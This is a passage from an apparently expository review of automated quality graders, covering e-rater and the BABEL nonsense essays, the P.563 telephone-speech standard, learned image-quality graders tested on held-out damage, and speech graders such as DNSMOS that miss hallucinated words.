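Attali and Burstein tested the second version of e-rater on more than 25,000 essays, each scored by two trained readers. They fitted the weights to the first reader's scores, then compared e-rater with the second reader. In all but one of the ten testing programmes, e-rater agreed with the second reader at least as well as the first reader did. The exception was a task in which business-school applicants analyse an argument, possibly because this task depends more on what the essay says.

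Attali and Burstein themselves warn against relying on such comparisons. They point out that a program that only counts words can agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other, but "clearly, such a system is not valid."

They preferred to compare the scores that the same student receives for different essays. Nearly 2,000 students had written two essays each. The correlation between a student's two e-rater scores was 0.59, compared with 0.58 for the average of two human raters. A single human rater was less consistent. But a student who writes long essays probably does so on every topic, so a program that only counted words might also give consistent scores. Both tests also use essays by students who were trying to do well in the usual way.

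### Essays written to mislead the grader

Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, asked experts in writing and related fields to write essays that the first version of e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved, then compared its scores with those of human readers. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, report that 26 of the 30 attempts to get too high a score worked, but only 10 of the 24 attempts to get too low a score did.

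The difference makes sense if the score depends on proxies for quality. A writer can get too high a score just by adding signs of good writing, but has to write a good essay without them to get too low a score. The most effective trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times, or to repeat one paragraph with a slightly different first sentence.

In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at MIT, and three students built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, which turns up to three keywords into an essay of grammatical-looking nonsense. They based it largely on Attali and Burstein's published list of features and finished it in four weeks. A typical sentence is "Society will always authenticate curriculum; some for assassinations and others to a concession."

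In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) reports submitting 38 such essays to ETS's practice website for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate schools. All of them scored between 4 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 6, and 16 received a 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, close to the site's limit of 1,000. Perelman made each long essay by generating two essays from the same keywords and mixing their paragraphs.

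ETS then repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. For *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 topics from five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. It already had flags for unusual essays, such as repetitive or off-topic ones, but none was triggered. A 2016 version with added features, including one for coherence, gave many more 3s, which Cahill and colleagues still considered much too high.

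They also compared the nonsense with real essays that e-rater had scored similarly. On the vocabulary feature, the two groups shared almost no values in any of the five tasks. The features could therefore have been used to detect the nonsense, but the formula turned the unusual values into a high score. In ordinary essays, rarer words go with better writing, and a weighted sum extends that trend to essays whose words are rarer than any real candidate's. NIQE's assumption that unusual statistics indicate damage would have worked better here.

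### How ETS replied

One of ETS's replies is that a human also reads the essays when the stakes are high. According to Wendler and Bridgeman, a human rater scored each GRE essay as of 2014, and e-rater checked that score. If the two scores were close, the human score stood, and otherwise a second human read the essay. E-rater's score never counted toward the final mark. But Perelman quotes an ETS web page from 2020 on which the final score is the average of the human's and e-rater's scores when the two closely agree.

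Under either arrangement, a BABEL essay should fail, because a human would give it a very low score and the large gap from e-rater's score would lead to a second human reading. Perelman's results come from a practice site where e-rater scored alone, so they don't show that nonsense could earn a 6 on the real GRE. The averaging rule matters more for smaller errors. If a human gives a padded essay a 3, e-rater gives it a 4, and the scores are close enough to average, the candidate gets 3.5 instead of 3.

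After the study by Powers and colleagues, ETS also had later versions of e-rater flag essays with repeated paragraphs and send them directly to human raters. To flag nonsense essays generated by BABEL, Cahill and colleagues trained a classifier on e-rater's own features, using both nonsense and real essays. It classified all 41,260 test essays correctly.

A flag that catches many honest candidates is useless, so they also ran the classifier on 434,656 essays from real examinations. They report 76 flagged essays in the abstract, but their counts for the separate tasks add up to 90. Both numbers are tiny, and human raters had given nearly all of the flagged essays the lowest score or declared them unscorable. Cahill and colleagues record that ETS received a patent on the method in 2023.

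This is a good result on BABEL essays, but it is little evidence of how well the detector handles other kinds of nonsense, because BABEL generated all the nonsense in both the training and test sets. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that essays with some nonsense in otherwise reasonable text may be harder to detect. They describe a common pattern in which someone discovers a trick and the developers then block it.

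They also tried a more general measure that needed no examples of nonsense. It is the average similarity between all pairs of content words in an essay, calculated from word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. A program learned these vectors from 100 billion words of news text.

On a task where candidates argued for an opinion, real essays averaged 0.132 and BABEL essays 0.093, with almost no overlap. On a task where candidates summarised two sources, real essays averaged 0.103 and overlapped considerably with BABEL essays. This suggests a learned feature can respond to incoherence without training on examples of it, although its designers chose it with BABEL in mind. The feature still wouldn't help with the two Waterloo essays, because an average over pairs of words doesn't change with word order.

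In ETS's remaining reply, Cahill and colleagues say that no student is likely to produce such incoherent text in an examination. Perelman agrees that nobody could use BABEL during an exam, but he worries that students will learn milder versions of its tricks, such as memorising rare words and padding their sentences.

Cahill and colleagues cite some evidence against his view. In an ETS study, researchers replaced up to 5 percent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80 to 90 percent of the essays kept the same e-rater score. Perelman objects that 5 percent is only ten words in a 200-word essay. That seems fair, but the study suggests that a short list of impressive words won't raise a candidate's score much.

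E-rater's scores for real GRE candidates are more worrying than its scores for the nonsense essays. Wendler and Bridgeman report that e-rater's average was almost identical to the human average for most groups. But e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human raters did, with no such gap for Taiwan or other Asian countries. According to Perelman, ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools might have students memorise long passages, which human raters would recognise as somewhat off topic while e-rater rewarded their good grammar and structure.

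That explanation is unproven. Later ETS research found that e-rater was too lenient on grammatical errors, tended to overvalue long essays and sometimes undervalued content, any of which could contribute to the gap. These candidates were not trying to fool e-rater. A high average agreement across all candidates would have hidden the problem, which ETS found by comparing groups. The size of the gap was one reason ETS recommended using e-rater on the GRE only as a check.

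### P.563 and the telephone

Telephone companies wanted a grader that needed no reference so that they could assess customers' live calls. Malfait, Berger and Kastner (2006) explain in *P.563* that earlier programs needed a copy of the signal from before it entered the network. An engineer could obtain one by sending a test recording, but not from a live call. To address this, the International Telecommunication Union published Recommendation P.563, *Single-ended method for objective speech quality assessment* (2004), which predicts a mean opinion score from the received signal alone.

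P.563 starts with groups of detectors for faults that engineers already knew from telephone networks. One group models the speaker's vocal tract and checks whether a human throat could plausibly make the sound, which helps detect robotic voices. Another measures strong background noise, and a third detects interruptions, such as moments when the signal cuts out.

The program then decides which fault is dominant, on the theory that listeners judge a bad call mainly by its most annoying defect. It uses the dominant fault to choose a formula for a preliminary score, then a final formula combines that score with further measurements to predict the mean opinion score. The program must use one of the existing formulas even for a call with a new kind of fault, whether or not the formula suits it.

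The C program that comes with P.563 also makes it harder to work out the standard's blind spots from its written description. The ITU specifies that the program takes precedence wherever the two conflict, so a careful reader of the text may still get some details wrong.

P.563 can detect a fault in a mobile call but understate its severity. In a test on speech from a common mobile-phone codec (a program that compresses speech for transmission) with radio errors, listeners' mean opinion scores ranged from about 1.2 to 4.0, while P.563's predictions for the same speech ranged only from about 3.0 to 3.6. A company that investigated only calls with a predicted score below 2.5 would investigate none of these, even though listeners rated some of them close to the worst possible.

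A rank correlation could not reveal this problem, because squeezing the scores into a narrow range doesn't change their order. The company could lower its risk by setting a separate threshold for this codec, but it would first need listeners' ratings of calls that use it. P.563 did better on undamaged speech and on speech with artificial noise that rises and falls with the voice. Researchers have long used such noise as a reference in listening tests, so the designers may well have been familiar with it.

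The P.563 standard was designed for narrow-band calls, which carry the traditional telephone range of roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, and not for today's high-definition calls. It also predicts listening quality, so it can miss problems that make a call hard to use even though it sounds fine. If each speaker's voice arrives a second late, the two will keep interrupting each other, but a recording of either voice can be flawless. A detector that receives only that recording cannot find the delay.

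Both e-rater and P.563 can predict human ratings well when the material resembles what their designers studied. Long words stop indicating a good writer if students use them just to raise their scores. A sudden silence indicates lost speech, but some phones fill the gap with a guess at the missing sound, which removes the silence but may still get the word wrong. Engineers make such changes to improve calls, so a proxy can stop working even when nobody is trying to cheat.

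## Learned image graders tested on damage left out of their training

BRISQUE's designers chose its 36 features and used training only to fit the final formula, whereas a neural grader also learns its features. *MetaIQA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a fairly typical neural grader of the same name.

MetaIQA takes a full-colour square of 224 by 224 pixels, cut at random from the picture, and passes it through ResNet18, a network originally built to recognise objects. Each layer of ResNet18 computes weighted sums over small neighbourhoods of the previous layer's output. MetaIQA averages the last layer's output over all positions in the square, and a further set of weights turns these averages into a score. During training, a program computes the squared error (ŷ − y)² between the score ŷ and the human rating y, changes every weight slightly to reduce this error, and then repeats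 the process with the next few pictures.

Training adjusts the weights in the early layers, which determine what the network measures, together with the weights that produce the score. If contrast helps predict the ratings, the network can learn to measure it even if no designer thought to include it. However, this takes a lot of data. Such networks have millions of weights, but the two databases in this section contain only 3,000 and 10,125 rated pictures. Many designers therefore start with a network that has already learned to recognise objects in photographs.

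Zhu and colleagues think this is a poor start, because recognising a dog is a different task from noticing that the picture of it is blurred. They use meta-learning instead, which means training a network to adapt quickly. In each round, the program picks five types of damage. For each type i, it starts from the current weights θ, takes six training steps on some of the pictures with that damage and six more on the rest, and records the resulting weights θᵢ. Then it updates

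θ ← θ + β · average of (θᵢ − θ)

where β starts at 0.01, so θ moves one percent of the way towards the average of the five results. The aim is to find weights from which a few steps are enough to handle any one type of damage, and hopefully a new type too.

### Leaving out one type at a time

Zhu and colleagues tested MetaIQA on TID2013, which contains 25 original pictures, each damaged in 24 ways at five strengths. They trained it on 23 types of damage and tested it on the 125 pictures with the remaining type, repeating this for each of the 24 types. They trained and tested BRISQUE the same way.

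Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality Assessment*, tested their own grader, MQAF, on damage left out of its training. MQAF stores 256 learned patterns, each a list of 2,048 numbers, which are meant to represent typical kinds of damage. In reference-free mode, it scores a picture by how strongly the picture's features match these patterns. In full-reference mode, it also compares the picture's features with those of the original and takes a weighted average of both results. The difference between its results in the two modes indicates how much the original helps.

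The table gives rank correlations with human ratings for seven of the held-out types. A contrast change stretches or compresses the differences between light and dark areas, and a brightness shift lightens or darkens the whole picture by the same amount. Local blocks are added squares that cover parts of the scene. Displaced patches are small pieces of the picture copied over nearby areas.

| Held-out damage | BRISQUE | MetaIQA | MQAF alone | MQAF with original |
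|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast change | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Brightness shift | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Local blocks | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Displaced patches | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Colour saturation | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| JPEG compression | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Average of all 24 types | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

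MetaIQA beats BRISQUE on all 24 types of damage. Its largest gains are on contrast and colour saturation, which BRISQUE's features mostly don't measure. This is the best evidence so far that learned features don't simply share the limits of the older ones, because it shows they can respond to a kind of damage that neither their design nor their training specifically targeted.

But BRISQUE can score low in this test even when its features respond to the damage. They miss a brightness shift, but they do respond to JPEG compression, where the regression only lacks rated examples. *Content-Distortion High-Order Interaction for Blind Image Quality Assessment* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) lists a rank correlation of 0.965 for BRISQUE on the JPEG pictures in LIVE when its training included JPEG, compared with 0.52 in this test, which left JPEG out. On KADID-10K, a larger database, BRISQUE scored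 −0.54 on held-out impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels over the picture. Its features must have responded to the noise, because it tended to give the noisiest pictures the best scores.

Giving MQAF the original image raises its average only from 0.87 to 0.91, and about five-sixths of that gain comes from brightness shifts, local blocks and displaced patches. In Lan and colleagues' table, MQAF does slightly worse with the original on five types of damage, including contrast change, although they write that results with the original are consistently superior for all types.

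### Problems with the comparison

Lan and colleagues compared their grader with others but apparently didn't rerun all of them. Their figures for MetaIQA and BRISQUE match those of Zhu and colleagues almost to the last digit. Copying published results is common, and harmless if everyone follows the same procedure, but it isn't clear that everyone does. For DBCNN, an earlier neural grader, Lan and colleagues' figures for the 24 types average 0.64, while Liu and colleagues report 0.83 in what should be the same test. MQAF leads MetaIQA by about 0.01, and each scores higher on twelve types, so I don't think their order shows which is better.

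The samples are also small. With 125 pictures, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value from about 0.24 to 0.54, even assuming the pictures are independent.

MetaIQA's training normally ends with fine-tuning, a few more training steps on rated pictures from the target task. In this test the target is the damage type left out of training, so fine-tuning on it would mean it was no longer left out. Zhu and colleagues write that they trained on the other types and tested on the remaining one, which suggests that they didn't fine-tune on it. But they don't specify which pictures the fine-tuning stage used, or whether they skipped it. The main result doesn't depend on this, because several neural graders without MetaIQA's procedure reach similar averages in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

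The test is also easier than it sounds, because it leaves out types of damage but not scenes. A grader that trains on 23 types trains on 115 damaged versions of each of the 25 scenes. It could in principle learn roughly how bright the lighthouse in one scene should be, and use that to recognise a version that is too dark. A grader in ordinary use has no such help. The poor results on brightness shifts are therefore more striking, and the good results on other types of damage are somewhat less striking.

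The ratings are also a problem if raters judge the damaged pictures against their originals, because the scores then partly measure faithfulness, which a reference-free grader cannot check. A slightly lightened photograph of a beach, for example, may look good to someone who has never seen the original. The results fit this explanation, since giving MQAF the original nearly doubles its correlation with the ratings on brightness shifts but does not improve it on JPEG compression. Some of the apparent weakness of learned features may therefore come from testing them against ratings that depend on the original.

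For types of damage left out of training, these studies report only correlations. As with P.563, a grader could rank the damaged pictures correctly and still score them all too high, so the correlations aren't enough to calculate how many it would let through.

### Damage with relatives in the training set

Liu and colleagues ran the held-out test on both TID2013 and KADID-10K, which has 81 original images and 25 types of damage at five strengths. Their own grader, CoDI-IQA, combines a network first trained to recognise objects, which supplies information about the picture's content, with another that was trained to distinguish types of damage. CoDI-IQA had the highest average of the eleven graders on both databases, 0.89 on TID2013 and 0.86 on KADID-10K, compared with 0.60 and 0.41 for BRISQUE.

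Its weak spots on TID2013 are familiar. It scored 0.48 on brightness shifts, 0.64 on local blocks and 0.66 on contrast changes, though it reached 0.76 on displaced patches. The results for brightness shifts vary a great deal between graders and between the two databases:

| Grader | Brightness shift, TID2013 | Brightness shift, KADID-10K |
|---|---|---|
| BRISQUE | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| HyperIQA | −0.03 | 0.69 |
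| DBCNN | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| MetaIQA | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| CoDI-IQA | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| ARNIQA | 0.63 | 0.70 |

All the graders in the table except BRISQUE are neural networks, and all of these networks do better on KADID-10K. A likely reason is that KADID-10K also has the damage types "brighten" and "darken", which stay in the training set when a team leaves out the brightness shift. A network can learn from them that a picture may be too light or too dark. BRISQUE can't use such examples for a uniform shift, but it reaches 0.58 on held-out "brighten", so that operation evidently does more than add a constant to every pixel.

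Similar types of damage in the training set seem to explain the brightness results better than KADID-10K's larger size does, though the two databases may also apply the "same" damage differently. The extra data did not help with contrast changes, where MetaIQA fell from 0.76 on TID2013 to 0.44 on KADID-10K and CoDI-IQA scored about the same on both.

Similar types of damage left in the training set probably account for many of the high scores as well. When Gaussian blur is the held-out type on KADID-10K, the training set still contains lens blur and motion blur, and CoDI-IQA scores 0.97. TID2013 has at least half a dozen kinds of noise, so leaving one out removes little. In such cases the test measures how well a grader handles a variation on familiar damage, which is useful to know but less than the phrase "unseen distortion" suggests.

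Training on a similar type of damage doesn't always help, however. KADID-10K includes two versions of a change in colour saturation. CoDI-IQA was tested on each version with the other available for training, and it scored 0.94 on one and 0.49 on the other. No grader in the comparison scored above 0.50 on the harder version.

CoDI-IQA's damage network was first trained, without human ratings, on KADIS, a collection of artificially damaged pictures from the team that made KADID-10K. Like KADID-10K, KADIS has 25 types of damage. This training taught the network to produce similar features for pictures with the same damage and different content. Liu and colleagues then kept the network fixed and left out one type at a time from the rated pictures. CoDI-IQA may therefore have already trained on unrated examples of a "held-out" type. ARNIQA, which did best on TID2013's brightness shift, learns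 about damage in a similar way.

This is a sensible way to build a grader, because damaged pictures are easier to produce than ratings. But in this report, a failure type is unanticipated only if it is absent from the training examples. The damage in KADIS doesn't qualify, because someone had to anticipate it to write the program that produced it.

### Damage that stays difficult after training

The obvious remedy for a grader's weakness on a held-out type is to add examples of that type to its training. This seems to work for contrast. On CSIQ, another database of artificially damaged pictures, CoDI-IQA reached 0.93 on contrast changes when its training included them.

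It may work less well for the other three weak types. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *GraphIQA*, trained a network to distinguish types of damage and to predict the strength of the damage on a scale from 1 to 5. They then checked whether the network's features for pictures with one type of damage fall into clusters that match the five strengths. Their measure is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the clusters and strengths are unrelated. It was 0.81 for lens blur and 0.77 for Gaussian blur, but only 0.24 for brightness shifts, 0.23 for colour blocks and 0.20 for displaced patches. The network had trained on all these types, so a lack of examples can't fully explain the low scores.

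Sun and colleagues say high accuracy on this measure was not their main concern, because they deliberately let the predictions vary with the content of the picture. The strength of the damage is also not the same as a human rating. Still, the types of damage with the lowest values are largely the ones on which the original helped MQAF most, which suggests the two may be related.

These graders probably miss brightness changes because a dim photograph of a bright room can look like a faithful photograph of a dim room. The damage from local blocks and displaced patches, however, is often visible in the picture itself, so the way the graders process a picture may be part of the reason they miss it.

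A picture in TID2013 is 512 by 384 pixels, so a 224 by 224 square covers about a quarter of it. If the blocks are in the top left corner and the program cuts its square from the bottom right, the network receives an undamaged piece with a bad rating. Blur and noise affect the whole picture, so any square contains the damage. Sun and colleagues cut 25 random squares from each picture when training their network, because some of the damage is local.

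Averaging causes a second difficulty. MetaIQA and MQAF average their features over all positions, so a small damaged area has little influence on the result, much as it had little influence on BRISQUE's histograms. CoDI-IQA instead computes a score s and a weight w for each position and combines them as

score = Σ(s · w) / Σw

Suppose a picture has 144 positions, of which 140 score 0.9 and four score 0.1. With equal weights the picture gets 0.88, only slightly below the 0.9 of an undamaged one. If the network has learned to give the four damaged positions ten times the weight of the others, the picture gets 0.72. CoDI-IQA also trains on larger squares, which cover three quarters of a TID2013 picture. The weighting and the larger squares may both have contributed to its 0.64 on local blocks, the best result of the eleven graders in that comparison, but Liu and colleagues did not test them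 separately on this type of damage.

### Phone photographs again

The phone photographs that Ghadiyaram and Bovik collected are a useful check because nobody added the damage deliberately. FRIQUEE, the best set of hand-chosen features, scored somewhat under 0.7 on them. Zhu and colleagues report 0.80 for MetaIQA after fine-tuning on part of the collection. CoDI-IQA reached 0.87, and 0.90 with a more powerful network for the content.

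Liu and colleagues also trained the stronger version of CoDI-IQA on KonIQ-10K, a separate collection of about 10,000 ordinary photographs, and applied it to the phone photographs without further training. It still reached 0.88, higher than BRISQUE did after training on the phone photographs themselves. The two collections surely share many kinds of damage, such as camera shake and poor light, so this doesn't test CoDI-IQA on damage left out of its training. But it is good evidence that learned features work much better than hand-chosen ones on realistic mixtures of damage.

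It is less clear that they do so by detecting the damage. Liu and colleagues also tested CoDI-IQA's two networks separately. After training on KonIQ-10K, the content network alone scored 0.77 on the phone photographs and the damage network alone 0.69. After training on KADID-10K, the content network scored 0.66 on TID2013 and the damage network 0.71. People's ratings of real photographs depend partly on the subject, and some subjects tend to go with some defects, such as concerts with noise. A grader can therefore gain accuracy by recognising a concert, but it will then be wrong about the rare concert photograph that is sharp and clean. The overall correlation doesn't show how often this happens.

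### Images made by generative models

TID2013 and KADID-10K contain damaged copies of good pictures. Image generators make different mistakes, such as a hand with six fingers, a shop sign in an alphabet that doesn't exist, or a staircase that could not stand up. None of the 49 types of damage in the two databases is much like these, so the averages of 0.85 and above are weak evidence of how well the same graders would detect them.

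Displaced patches are perhaps the most similar damage type to an extra finger, since both can have ordinary texture and be wrong only because of where they are. On KADID-10K, the best of the eleven graders reached 0.60 on held-out displaced patches, and CoDI-IQA reached 0.57. These results are a reason for caution, but the two faults are only loosely alike. A network that has learned to recognise objects may well have features that respond to an odd hand, and training on rated examples of odd hands could teach it to lower the score for them. BRISQUE certainly has no such features.

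A mismatch between an image and its prompt is harder to detect in one respect, because the image itself may have nothing wrong with it. If a user asks for three dogs and gets a beautiful picture of two, the grader needs the prompt and has to count the dogs. Generated images also usually have no original, so the grader can't make the comparison that helped MQAF most with brightness shifts, blocks and patches.

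## Speech graders, human listeners and fluent wrong words

The held-out tests on images only imitated an unanticipated failure, but a real one occurred in speech research. Between 2020 and 2022, several teams published neural graders for cleaned-up or synthesised speech. Around the same time, a new kind of clean-up program began to spread that could turn a noisy recording into clear, natural speech with the wrong words.

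### DNSMOS and related graders

A noise suppressor removes background noise from speech, for example during a video call. In *DNSMOS*, Reddy, Gopal and Cutler (2020) built a grader for such programs at Microsoft, partly because P.563 worked only for narrow-band calls and a few types of damage. They ran 600 noisy recordings through more than 200 noise suppressors and had online listeners rate about 120,000 clips, each around nine seconds long.

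DNSMOS converts a clip into a spectrogram, a grid of the sound's energy in each frequency band at each moment. Four layers similar in kind to MetaIQA's then compute 64 features at every position in the grid. The network keeps only the highest value of each feature, and a few more layers turn these 64 numbers into a predicted mean opinion score.

Unlike the averaging in MetaIQA, keeping the highest value prevents eight clean seconds from diluting a short burst of distortion. But it also discards the order of the sounds. The layer sizes imply that each feature value depends on only about 0.4 seconds of the recording, enough for a syllable or two. DNSMOS can therefore respond to a distorted syllable but has almost no way to process a sentence as a whole. If someone reads out a phone number with a long pause after every digit, and an editor swaps two of the digits, the score should barely change.

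Reddy and colleagues averaged the grader's scores for all clips from each noise suppressor and compared these averages with the listeners'. The rank correlation was 0.94, compared with 0.84 for the best of three graders that used the clean original. Ratings of individual clips were much less reliable, with a correlation of only about 0.5 between two panels that rated the same clips.

The first version of the network did worse on a test set that included singing, emotional speech and several languages, most of which were rare or absent in its training data. Its rank correlation fell to 0.65 there. The team then trained a second network of the same design on a mixture of the listeners' ratings (80 percent) and the first network's predictions (20 percent), which reduces some of the noise in the ratings. The second network reached 0.90, but only 0.61 on singing. A learned speech grader can therefore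 work on unfamiliar material, at least when the damage still comes from noise suppressors.

Removing noise often damages the voice, and a single score can't separate the two effects. In one competition, listeners rated the background 1.58 points higher after one noise suppressor had processed the recordings, but the speech 0.78 points lower, so the overall rating rose by just 0.19. In *DNSMOS P.835*, Reddy, Gopal and Cutler (2021) used ratings of about 30,000 clips from that competition and Microsoft's own tests to train a version of DNSMOS that scores speech, background noise and overall quality separately. When scores were averaged for each noise suppressor, their linear correlation with listeners' ratings was 0.94 for speech and 0.98 for both background noise and overall quality. Reddy and colleagues attribute these high correlations partly to the limited range of damage the grader had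 to cover.

Two other graders are in common use. *NISQA* (Mittag, Naderi and colleagues, 2021) predicts ratings of overall quality, noisiness, coloration (an unnatural timbre), discontinuity and loudness. *UTMOS* (2022) combines a neural network with simpler models to predict ratings of synthetic speech, and *SAMOS* (2024) describes that network as widely used for this purpose. None of these graders has an output for whether the words are right.

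### How generative enhancement changes the words

Older neural programs for speech enhancement are predictive, meaning they map a noisy recording to a single estimate of the clean one. If a passing lorry drowns out a syllable, the result will probably be muffled at that point. A generative program has learned what clean speech is like in general, and produces clean speech that fits the noisy recording. It can fill the gap with a clear syllable that the speaker never said, turning "fifteen" into "fifty".

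Researchers call this hallucination. *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Saijo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a discrepancy between the noisy and the enhanced speech in what is said or in the speaker's characteristics. An enhanced recording with all the right words in a different person's voice is therefore also a hallucination.

De Oliveira, Richter and colleagues (2023), in *On the Behavior of Intrusive and Non-intrusive Speech Enhancement Metrics*, compared the two approaches by training the same network architecture both ways. They used a speech recogniser to measure word accuracy, and two reference-free graders, DNSMOS and WV-MOS:

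| Average | Noisy input | Predictive | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word accuracy | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| DNSMOS, speech score | 2.67 | 3.24 | 3.42 |
| WV-MOS | 0.50 | 3.05 | 3.46 |

Both graders scored the generative program higher, although it recovered far fewer words. The correlation between DNSMOS's speech score and word accuracy was 0.65 across the predictive program's recordings and 0.35 across the generative program's. In Page's terms, clean sound had been a proxy for correct words. With predictive programs, the recordings that sound bad tend to be the ones with lost words, so a grader that measures only sound will appear to measure the words too, but this connection is weaker with generative programs.

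WV-MOS differed in that its correlation with word accuracy was higher for the generative program (0.69) than for the predictive one (0.61). It uses a network pretrained on a large amount of speech, and de Oliveira and colleagues suggest that this network's features contain some information about language. If so, better features can help detect hallucination. But they didn't help enough to choose between the two programs, since WV-MOS also gave the generative one the higher average score.

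### The results of the URGENT 2025 challenge

The URGENT challenge is a competition for speech enhancement programs that must handle many kinds of damage, including noise, echo, wind and lost data packets. The 2025 organisers tested programs on 900 recordings, 150 in each of six languages, and ranked them on 14 measures. One entry, T13, was purely generative. The table compares it with the unprocessed audio and the overall winner, T1, which is predictive.

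| Measure | Noisy audio | T1 | T13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNSMOS | 1.90 | 2.88 | 3.10 |
| NISQA | 1.58 | 3.22 | 3.74 |
| UTMOS | 1.55 | 2.09 | 2.53 |
| Listeners' mean opinion score (English only) | 2.13 | 3.24 | 3.69 |
| Character accuracy | 73.4% | 79.8% | 67.9% |
| Speaker similarity | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.47 |

The program T13 came first with the human listeners and on all three reference-free graders, DNSMOS, NISQA and UTMOS. But a speech recogniser transcribed fewer characters correctly from T13's output than from the noisy audio it was given, and its speaker similarity was the lowest in the competition. T13 finished 13th overall because the ranking also used measures that compare the output with a clean recording or a transcript.

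The scores by language show how little DNSMOS registered the problem:

| Language | Character accuracy, noisy audio | Character accuracy, T1 | Character accuracy, T13 | DNSMOS, T13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 80.8% | 86.4% | 80.9% | 2.97 |
| German | 76.8% | 82.0% | 74.0% | 3.10 |
| French | 67.3% | 75.8% | 68.6% | 3.14 |
| English | 70.3% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 3.17 |
| Japanese | 74.5% | 75.1% | 36.8% | 3.07 |
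| Chinese | 69.3% | 75.3% | 20.1% | 3.16 |

T13 got a higher DNSMOS score on Chinese, where its output was mostly wrong, than on Spanish, where it was most accurate. Saijo and colleagues report similar trends for NISQA and UTMOS.

The official training data included no Japanese. The organisers found that some of T13's output for very noisy Japanese recordings resembled English or another European language. The same happened where T13 had to fill gaps left by lost packets. The lack of Japanese training data can't fully explain T13's poor results on Japanese, because T13 did even worse on Chinese, which the data did include.

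The overall figure of 67.9 percent also makes T13 look better than its results in the separate languages do, as their plain average is only 58.1 percent. The organisers probably pooled all the characters before calculating the overall figure. Chinese and Japanese, where T13 did worst, need far fewer characters per sentence than European languages, so those results would then count least.

T13 does better on another measure, Levenshtein phone similarity, which compares the sequence of speech sounds in the output with the sequence in the clean recording. T13 scored 0.59, below most other programs but above the noisy audio's 0.51, so it is not certain that its output kept less of the original content than the noisy audio did. But T13 clearly preserved much less than T1, which scored 0.74, so the reference-free graders ranked the two in the wrong order on preserving content.

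### What the listeners were asked

The organisers had time to collect ratings only for English, where they expected little hallucination because English made up most of the training data. The listeners may have heard a good recording with an occasional wrong word, so T13's first place doesn't show that people fail to notice wrong words.

Sach, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing*, later also ran the listening test in German, Chinese and Japanese. Of the 13 programs whose results they list, T13 came third in German, fourth in Japanese and second in Chinese, even though a speech recogniser got only a fifth of the Chinese characters right. Sach and colleagues comment that the speech "sounds like English", or whichever language is being tested, without actually being that language.

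The team asked for fluent listeners and gave all instructions in the target language, but couldn't guarantee that they were native speakers. In the first stage, 82 percent of the English ratings passed the reliability checks, but only 41 percent of the Chinese and 29 percent of the Japanese ones did. The team excluded the ratings that failed, but such low pass rates suggest that attentive listeners fluent in Chinese or Japanese were hard to find.

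The test's design explains much of this. Listeners heard one recording at a time, without the clean recording or a transcript, and answered the question "How do you rate the overall quality of the following speech sample?" If a program changed "fifteen" to "fifty", they could not have known. A fluent listener can notice nonsense syllables without a reference, but may still give a 4 if they take the question to be about the sound.

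A grader fitted to such ratings will also miss fluent wrong words. Suppose listeners give fluent recordings an average of 4.0 whether or not the words are right, and a grader detects every wrong word and gives the recordings that contain them 3.0. Its expected squared error on those recordings is higher by (4.0 − 3.0)² = 1 than if it had predicted 4.0, so training will push its prediction back up to 4.0. New features would have let BRISQUE detect a brightness shift, but they can't help here because the ratings are the same for right and wrong words. More examples of hallucinated speech can't help either if listeners rate them in the same way.

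Human listeners don't ignore hallucination as completely as DNSMOS does. T13's rating fell from 3.69 in English to 3.11 in Japanese, while that of T3, one of the strongest competitors, fell only from 3.44 to 3.39. Listeners evidently disliked something about T13's Japanese output, so a grader trained on many such ratings might learn a small penalty for it. DNSMOS couldn't have learned this penalty because its training ratings came from mostly English recordings and predate these programs.

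People who rate text can be in the same position as the URGENT listeners. A rater who saw only the chatbot's reply about the second floor, and was asked to rate its overall quality, would have little reason to mark it down. So a grader trained on quick ratings of chatbot answers could in principle learn to reward fluent mistakes for the same reason as a speech grader.

### Listening tests that could catch wrong words

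Researchers still mostly train and test speech graders on ratings of overall quality. In *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), teams predicted listeners' ratings of 4,032 recordings from six enhancement programs, and the best rank correlation was 0.779. In a second task, teams predicted how listeners would compare two programs' versions of the same recording, and the best team reached only 0.487. Comparing two versions may show a listener that the words differ, but the listener still has to guess which version is right.

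The next URGENT challenge dealt with the problem by checking the words before involving any listeners. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *ICASSP 2026 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* that the organisers first ranked programs with automatic measures, including character accuracy, speaker similarity and whether the output was still in the right language. Only the top six reached the listening test, which decided the final order. A program like T13 would probably not have been among them. This works for a competition with transcripts and clean originals, but not for a company that wants to monitor live calls.

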